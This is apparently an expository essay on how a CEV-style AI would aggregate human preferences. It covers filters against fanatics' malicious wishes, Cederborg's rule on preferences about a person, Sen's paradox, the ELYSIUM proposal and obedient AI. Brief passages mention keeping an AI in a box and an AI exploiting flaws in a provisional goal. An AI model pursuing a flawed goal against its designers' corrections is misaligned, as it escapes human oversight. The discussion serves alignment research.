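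If the contributors reject it, the AI starts again with all living humans but leaves out the parts of people that would neither consult others' wishes nor care about their welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors then vote on this fallback CEV, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

Restricting the contributors to a yes-or-no vote helps even if they negotiate in the same kind of parliament as everyone else. A few fanatics among them couldn't threaten the rest with a worse punishment, because the contributors can only approve or reject the one proposed. The others would have no reason to compromise and would vote the punishment down. The check would fail if fanatics had provided most of the money and work.

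Yudkowsky expects Alice, who contributed nothing to the project, to demand that it altruistically include the part of her that would act against everyone else if it could. He replies that the project will try including that part, but if the result is bad enough, she has no complaint that others need to accept. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors may unilaterally remove that part of her, and if it isn't, she is defending something unacceptable.

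This is a good answer to a plain egoist, but a fanatic can avoid it. He can consistently believe that people may impose the true faith by force and that nobody may use force against it. This belief gives him a complaint, though only people who share his faith have any reason to accept it. So the argument shows that the contributors aren't hypocrites, but it doesn't show that the fanatic is one.

Alice might also object that the AI would be excluding part of her for what that part would do with unchecked power, which she has never had and never will. The contributors could reply that exclusion isn't meant as a punishment. Everyone who remains in the count would either consult her wishes or care about her welfare, so she would probably be treated far better than the excluded part of her would treat them.

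A more serious problem is deciding who counts as "others". The cruel majority that Yudkowsky fears would hurt artificial people, but many of its members might still consult their fellow humans and look after them if they had unchecked power. If "others" means existing humans, the filter would keep these members and the wish it was supposed to remove. If it includes minds that don't exist yet, the filter would exclude them, but the designers would have to say which possible minds people must care about. The contributors could still reject the result in the second vote, but then the AI would shut down and nobody would get anything from it.

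### Three cases

The fanatics want to hurt people, but the filters also have to handle people with other motives. Bob values exactly one option, and variance normalisation gives him more influence because his tastes are so narrow. Others would cause suffering for a kind reason. Suppose Mira, a historian, wants the AI to re-create everyone who has ever lived and let them relive their lives exactly, so that nobody is forgotten. She knows that vast numbers of them would suffer, and she regrets it.

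| Filter | The fanatics | Bob | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's, against malice | Excludes them if their wish is malicious | Keeps him unless he values the harm itself | Keeps her |
| Dworkin's, against external preferences | Excludes them | Excludes him unless his option concerns his own enjoyment | Depends on whether this is her own project |
| Yudkowsky's fallback | Excludes them if they would disregard heretics | Excludes him unless his option is to consult or care for others | Probably keeps her |

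Goodin's reasons would give the same results as Harsanyi's rule here, unless Bob or Mira wished they wanted something else.

Bob might want the whole solar system arranged as a work of art and not care that people are in the way. Harsanyi's rule keeps this preference because it isn't malicious. Yudkowsky's fallback removes it because Bob would ignore everyone else if he had unchecked power. Without that preference, Bob would be indifferent between all the options, so his standard deviation would be zero. The AI can't divide by zero, so it would have to leave him out altogether. But someone who likes one design in a million, and otherwise cares about other people, would pass all three filters and keep the extra influence that variance normalisation gives to unusual tastes. That influence comes from the rescaling, so filtering what people want doesn't remove it.

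Harsanyi would count both Mira's wish and Ana's objection to the suffering. Under range normalisation, two people like Mira could therefore outweigh one like Ana, no matter how many minds suffered.

Dworkin's filter could have a worse result if it counted Mira's wish and excluded Ana's objection. Ana's objection is external because it concerns what happens to other beings. Mira's wish is also external if it concerns what the re-created people get. But BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short account of Dworkin's distinction, describes a personal preference as one about what a person does or gets, and Mira could say that re-creating the dead is her life's work, and so something she does. Her wish would then count. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good", and whether Mira's wish counts depends on that definition.

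### Punishment as a duty

The hardest wishes to classify are those of people who want to punish the wicked because they think justice requires it. A fanatic may say that he bears heretics no more ill will than a judge bears the people he sentences. If that is true, Harsanyi's ban on malice doesn't clearly apply. The AI could ignore every wish that someone should suffer, whatever the motive, but it would also ignore an assault victim's wish to see her attacker get the prison sentence she thinks he deserves, though it could still count her wish to be safe. People who value punishment only as protection would accept this, but people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer would say that the AI had rejected their idea of justice before anyone could argue for it.

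Dworkin's filter excludes the wish to punish without any need to read motives, but only because it excludes concern for others as well.

Yudkowsky's filter may miss hostile preferences. Jeff, the activist who would punish anyone still eating meat after reflection, would use unchecked power to carefully extrapolate everyone's wishes and find out who was guilty. A fanatic who believes that pain purifies the soul could say that he cares about the welfare of heretics. To exclude him, the designers would need their own definition of welfare, but CEV was supposed to spare them from settling such questions for everyone else.

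In a parliament with a random-dictator baseline, even a small error in the filter would be serious. Suppose 1% of humanity are fanatics and the filter catches 999 of every 1,000. About 80,000 fanatics would remain, or one person in 100,000. If Ana's concern is proportional to numbers and the threat is again 10²⁴ tormented minds, her delegate would accept up to 10¹⁹ tormented minds, which is 10,000 times as many as eight fanatics could obtain. In a sum of range-normalised preferences, the same 80,000 people could add at most 80,000 units to a total that covers eight billion people.

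## Giving each person a say over preferences about them

A ban on malicious or external preferences applies the designers' standard to everyone. Cederborg would instead let the person a preference is about decide whether it counts. If a fanatic wants the AI to hurt a man called Steve, the AI would count that wish only if Steve agreed.

### The rule about Steve

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg adds one rule to the parliament. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if the preference counts as concern for his well-being, or if he would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule protects everyone whose preferences the AI consults.

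The rule removes the fanatics' leverage before the bargaining starts. The AI would ignore a vote for the maximum punishment because it expresses a preference about the heretics that the heretics wouldn't approve of. Cederborg claims that this works on essentially any common-sense reading of the rule. He wants to show that the danger in the original parliament is avoidable, but he doesn't expect everyone to see it as a danger. Someone who hates all humans would welcome it, and someone who just wants a powerful AI launched as soon as possible wouldn't care.

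It also makes no difference how many people want to hurt Steve. Dr. Evil's trillion copies could outvote humanity in an ordinary count, but if they all wanted Steve to suffer, the AI would still ignore those wishes.

Steve's approval is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Cederborg has pointed out that people in the past wrote long private reflections on whether they deserved hell. Suppose one of them concluded that he did, and still thought so after extrapolation. He would approve of the fanatics' wish to punish him, so the AI would count that wish. The fanatics could then use the threat of his punishment against his sister, who loves him and has approved none of their wishes.

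The AI must also separate preferences about Steve from everything else that people want. Suppose Ben rates a beach holiday at 10 if Steve comes and 2 if he doesn't, and a city holiday at 5 either way. Steve doesn't want Ben's wish for his company to count. The AI then has to rate the beach as if Steve's presence made no difference to Ben, but Ben's preferences don't show whether that rating should be 10, 2 or something in between. Whether Ben goes to the beach or the city depends on that rating.

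### Steve's knuckles

Cederborg's rule is an example of a more general requirement in the same post, that each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. One of his examples is about people who crack their knuckles. Suppose Steve loves cracking his, and everyone else would slightly prefer that he didn't. Under range normalisation, Steve's wish counts for at most 1, even if nothing matters more to him. If each of eight billion other people has a thousandth of their range at stake, their wishes add up to eight million, so Steve has to stop.

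For Steve's say over his own knuckles to be "meaningful", it would have to carry enormous weight. Even if the AI multiplied it by a million, he would still lose by eight to one. Any fixed multiplier fails if enough people, or enough created voters, join the other side, but a veto works no matter how many there are.

The rule itself doesn't clearly protect Steve's habit. Some people may want him to stop for the sake of his joints, and because that wish expresses concern for his well-being, the AI would count it without asking him. Extrapolation might correct a mistaken belief about joints, but it wouldn't change the minds of people who want him to give up skydiving, which really is dangerous. Taken literally, the general requirement makes no exception for kind wishes, so Steve would have influence over those too.

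Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can meet this requirement. His argument covers every version of CEV and also an AI run by majority vote, which Elon Musk once advocated in a tweet. Such an AI treats the choice of which preferences about Steve to adopt like any other choice, so billions of other people make it. Cederborg finds this unsurprising because a group and a person are different kinds of thing. If a man wants to upload his mind and leave no living cells behind, an AI that does what he wants might destroy every cell in his body, and nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood him. An AI could likewise do exactly what humanity wants and be terrible for individual humans.

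The analogy shows that a group's wishes needn't be good for its members, but not that they would usually be bad. A group's wishes come from those of its members, whereas the man's cells have no wishes to combine. Most people care far more about their own lives than about a stranger's knuckles.

Whether Cederborg's conclusion holds depends on what it means for a group to want something. If a group wants whatever nearly all its members prefer on each question, then the group wants Steve to stop, and an AI that lets him carry on isn't doing what the group wants. But the same eight billion people might also prefer a general rule against voting on anyone's habits, since most of them have a habit that annoys somebody. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. If the stakeholders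 agreed to leave one another's habits alone, an AI could do what the group wants in that sense and still let Steve decide what to do with his knuckles.

Cederborg himself says that a group has no will until someone picks a procedure for settling disagreements, including disagreements about how to settle them. That makes it hard to rule out a procedure with individual vetoes. He would reply that an AI with such vetoes no longer does what a group wants, but this is mostly a dispute about labels.

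Cederborg wants each person's influence to be part of the AI's design from the start, so that the vetoes are in force before the delegates negotiate. Cederborg imagines a designer called John who builds the original parliament and says that the delegates will negotiate their way to some other version if it is a good idea. But the fanatics' delegates would take part in that negotiation, and they could refuse to agree unless the others accepted the lesser punishment.

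### Two men and one book

Sen found a similar conflict between individual liberty and the wishes of a group. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he argued that society should let people sleep on their backs or their bellies as they please, even if a majority is "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back". His condition requires only that at least two people can each settle one choice between two outcomes. He proved that no method can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everybody does, for every possible set of preferences.

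His example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

| | Lewd | Prude |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Middle | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
| Worst | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy corrupting Prude even more than reading the book. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd have it, which he thinks would be more dangerous.

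If each man decides about his own reading, Prude's choice makes "nobody reads it" better than "Prude reads it", and Lewd's choice makes "Lewd reads it" better than "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". As Econlib explains, society's preferences then go in a circle, so for every outcome there is another that society prefers.

Sen's proof doesn't apply directly to Cederborg's rule, because the rule gives people a say over which preferences count, while Sen's condition lets them settle outcomes. In Sen's example, suppose neither man approves of the other's wish about him, and neither wish counts as concern for the other's well-being. The AI then ignores Lewd's wish that Prude read the book and Prude's wish that Lewd not read it. Lewd still wants to read it and Prude still doesn't, so the AI gives the book to Lewd. The rule avoids Sen's contradiction by giving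 up the Pareto principle, since both men would have preferred Prude to read the book.

The men can do better if each consents to the AI counting the other's wish about him. Their full rankings then apply again, and the AI can give the book to Prude. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a discussion of the case in which the men agree to this and Sen considers the result illiberal. The result seems less illiberal if Prude could have refused and kept his freedom not to read.

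One could also escape the paradox by supposing that people don't have such meddlesome preferences. List considers this in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, which discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom. On Pettit's view, people aren't free if others have the power to interfere with them at will, even if those others happen to be kind. List argues that this kind of freedom also faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that Pettit can't easily escape it by restricting which preferences people have. Cederborg similarly wants Steve to be safe whatever other people want. His rule lets people have any preferences and restricts only which ones the AI counts.

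### Minds that are not Steve

The rule protects only the people whose preferences the AI consults. The 10¹⁵ minds the AI would create for each heretic aren't among them, so they have no say. The rule protects them only if a wish to torment them counts as a wish about the heretic. In a variant of the case, Ana takes Steve's place and the minds resemble her daughter.

Read literally, the rule treats a preference as being about Ana only if it concerns what happens to her. If the fanatics would prefer that the minds suffer even when Ana's own life is exactly the same either way and she never finds out, that preference isn't about her, and the AI counts it. The fanatics can no longer threaten to torture her, but they can still threaten to torment 10²⁴ minds that she would care about, which was the entire threat in the earlier illustration with eight fanatics. Her delegate knows about the minds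 even if she never will, so it still accepts the torment of 10¹⁵ of them, and the rule, on this reading, hardly changes the result.

The AI could instead consider why the fanatics want the minds to suffer. If they would lose interest once Ana stopped caring about the minds, they are using the minds to hurt her. Their wish is then about Ana, and she can refuse to have it counted. This is probably closer to the common-sense reading Cederborg has in mind, and it stops his fanatics, whose purpose is to punish her. But it requires the AI to judge people's motives, as Harsanyi's ban on malice does.

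This reading also allows minds to suffer for reasons that have nothing to do with Ana or any other existing person. Sid might enjoy tormenting them whether or not anyone cares about them. Another fanatic might think that created heretics deserve punishment for their own heresy. Ben might want a million suffering minds because they trim the hedges. Suppose eight people like Sid, out of eight billion, want to torment 10²⁴ minds for fun but would settle for 10¹⁵. In the parliament, Ana's delegate would accept their offer just as it accepted the fanatics'.

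A broader reading would give Ana a say over any preference that affects something she cares about. The table compares it with the other two:

| Wish | About Ana if it concerns what happens to her | About Ana if it aims to hurt her | About Ana if it affects anything she cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture Ana out of hatred | Needs her approval | Needs her approval | Needs her approval |
| Torment minds like her daughter to hurt her | Counts | Needs her approval | Needs her approval |
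| Torment created minds for fun | Counts | Counts | Needs her approval |
| Create suffering minds to trim hedges | Counts | Counts | Needs her approval |

The broadest reading seems to protect the minds best, but it has to apply to Sid as well. Ana's wish to spare the minds affects something he cares about, which is tormenting them, so he can refuse to have her wish counted. If he and Ana both refuse, the AI ignores both wishes and has no reason to avoid creating suffering minds as a side effect of something else.

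Cederborg wouldn't accept the broadest reading. He says that giving people overlapping control over everything they care about leads to contradictions. His requirement avoids these by giving each person influence only over which preferences about that person the AI adopts.

The drawback is that nobody has a guarantee about what will happen to them. Ana's wish that Ben stop drumming is about Ben, but her wish for a quiet night is about herself, so the AI could ignore the first and still silence the drums to satisfy the second. Similarly, someone who wants the whole solar system arranged as a work of art may have no preferences about the people in the way, so the AI could take Steve's house apart for that person without counting any wish about Steve.

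Cederborg calls the influence requirement necessary but not sufficient. He worries that a future proposal could include it and every other feature then known to be necessary, but still lead to something like the lesser punishment because of a subtler flaw.

### Who speaks for the created minds

Under Cederborg's rule, the created minds depend on people like Ana for protection. The AI counts her wish to spare them because it isn't about any other participant, but weighs it against everyone else's wishes.

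Designers could extend the rule to the created minds. If the minds became full participants, Dr. Evil could gain votes by making copies of himself, so the designers might give each mind a say only over preferences about it. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil could then refuse to let the AI count anyone's wish to torment them, but they couldn't help make him emperor. Sid's wish would need the approval of the minds he wants to torment, while Ben's wish for neat hedges wouldn't need approval from the minds that do the trimming, because it isn't about them.

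Before creating a mind, the AI would also have to know whether that mind would approve. Since the AI designs the mind, it could look for one that would. The general requirement would also exclude a couple's wish for a happy child, because the child can't approve of anything yet. Cederborg's rule would count that wish as concern for the child's well-being. The general requirement would need a similar exception, or a substitute for the child's consent.

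A trustee could speak for minds that don't exist yet and refuse any wish to make them suffer. Someone would have to appoint the trustee and decide how much suffering is acceptable in an otherwise good life. The designers would then be making the kind of judgement that Cederborg's rule lets Steve make for himself.

### A separate world for each person

If people's wishes conflict mainly because they share a world, an AI could give each of them a separate one. Steve could then crack his knuckles where nobody would hear him. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024), a LessWrong contributor, suggests building every person a private utopia from their extrapolated wishes. An AI advocate would represent each person. A few rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's utopia as a weapon. Roko thinks wishes about the whole universe matter less to people than wishes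 about their own surroundings.

Cederborg replied with an example in which a man called Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone but believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate tries to punish him. The advocate isn't allowed to torture any mind it creates, and each mind must enthusiastically consent to being created. It therefore designs "OldSteve", a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, though no one tortures him. Steve thinks of OldSteve as himself in an important sense, and the advocate can make many slightly different copies.

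Roko suggested hiding people from one another, so that Bob's advocate wouldn't know that Steve exists. Cederborg answered that Bob would have to forget every conversation he had had about Steve, and that a clever AI might still find Steve through his effects on other people. The gaps in Bob's memory would also make it harder to extrapolate what he wants.

Roko also suggested letting people stop something in another utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses, after which both sides' resources would be destroyed. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine others. If everyone had an equal share, the ten would give up nine of their shares to destroy the other nine people's shares, then live on the one they had left. In the same way, a 55% majority could give up 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45%, and keep the remaining 10%.

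Roko replied that the system would have to forbid threats, and that a majority that determined would probably stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg answered that his majority might simply want to hurt the minority, without making threats. Roko had earlier admitted having no fully satisfactory way to stop people from demanding rights over one another's utopias.

Cederborg compares the situation to keeping an AI in a box. If it matters that the AI stays in the box, it is safer to build one that doesn't want to leave than to try to find every hole in it. He would likewise stop Bob's advocate from adopting the wish to punish Steve, rather than rely on rules to restrain it afterwards. Without that wish, the advocate would have no reason to create OldSteve.

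But Sid's advocate might create similar minds because Sid enjoys watching them suffer, and that wish isn't about Steve. Separate worlds could make such minds harder to protect, because people outside Sid's utopia might not know about them. Roko expected many people to want a utopia full of others who rank below them. He saw no clear boundary between a life that a created mind accepts and one that harms it, but thought informed consent was the best boundary available, perhaps with a check on how much of the mind's existence was miserable.

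### Provisional goals and obedient AI

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, regards any current description of CEV as a provisional answer to what a powerful AI should aim for. An AI that pursued such an answer too hard would exploit the mistakes in it, so people should keep improving the description and the AI should accept their corrections. Nesov says that any version of CEV that turns out to be a bad thing to aim for isn't a properly constructed CEV. He also doubts that CEV has to put the group before the individual. It could give people and small groups more influence within their own boundaries, much as homes and countries do.

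Cederborg objects that this definition makes it impossible to criticise CEV. John could defend the original parliament in the same way, by blaming every terrible outcome on a faulty extrapolation. Cederborg adds that any safety measure meant to catch mistakes might fail, so the designers' aim still matters.

Nesov's caution would be useful for Cederborg's rule, because the rule depends heavily on what "about Steve" means and the designers could easily get that wrong. But designers who are willing to accept corrections still need a way to decide which corrections to make. If Nesov would allow individual boundaries within CEV, he and Cederborg may disagree more about the name than about what to build.

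Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the first human-level AIs will have any such goal. He expects them to follow instructions, because that is easier to achieve and their builders would rather have an AI serve their own aims than everyone's. He considers Cederborg's kind of analysis valuable but would first look for flaws in the goals developers are most likely to use.

Cederborg replies that an obedient AI wouldn't stop someone from building a more ambitious one later. The Arbital page on CEV assumes that a more limited AI comes first. If governments enforced a pause in AI development, they might also be able to decide what gets built afterwards. Herd agrees with nearly all of this but thinks a pause is very unlikely.

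Cederborg also doubts that the obedient AI would reliably choose a good goal for its successor, because it would need a standard for judging goals and its designers would have to supply one.

There might not be much time to find that standard. Suppose the UN Security Council controlled the obedient AI and its five permanent members had agreed on which successor to build. If a new political movement seemed about to take power in one of those countries, the current governments might launch the successor early because they could soon lose the chance.

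An obedient AI wouldn't give Steve a say either, unless he was giving the instructions. It would adopt whatever preferences its operator had about him. Cederborg thinks any AI that adopts preferences about Steve without giving him meaningful influence over them would probably be very bad for Steve, so his warning applies to an obedient AI too.
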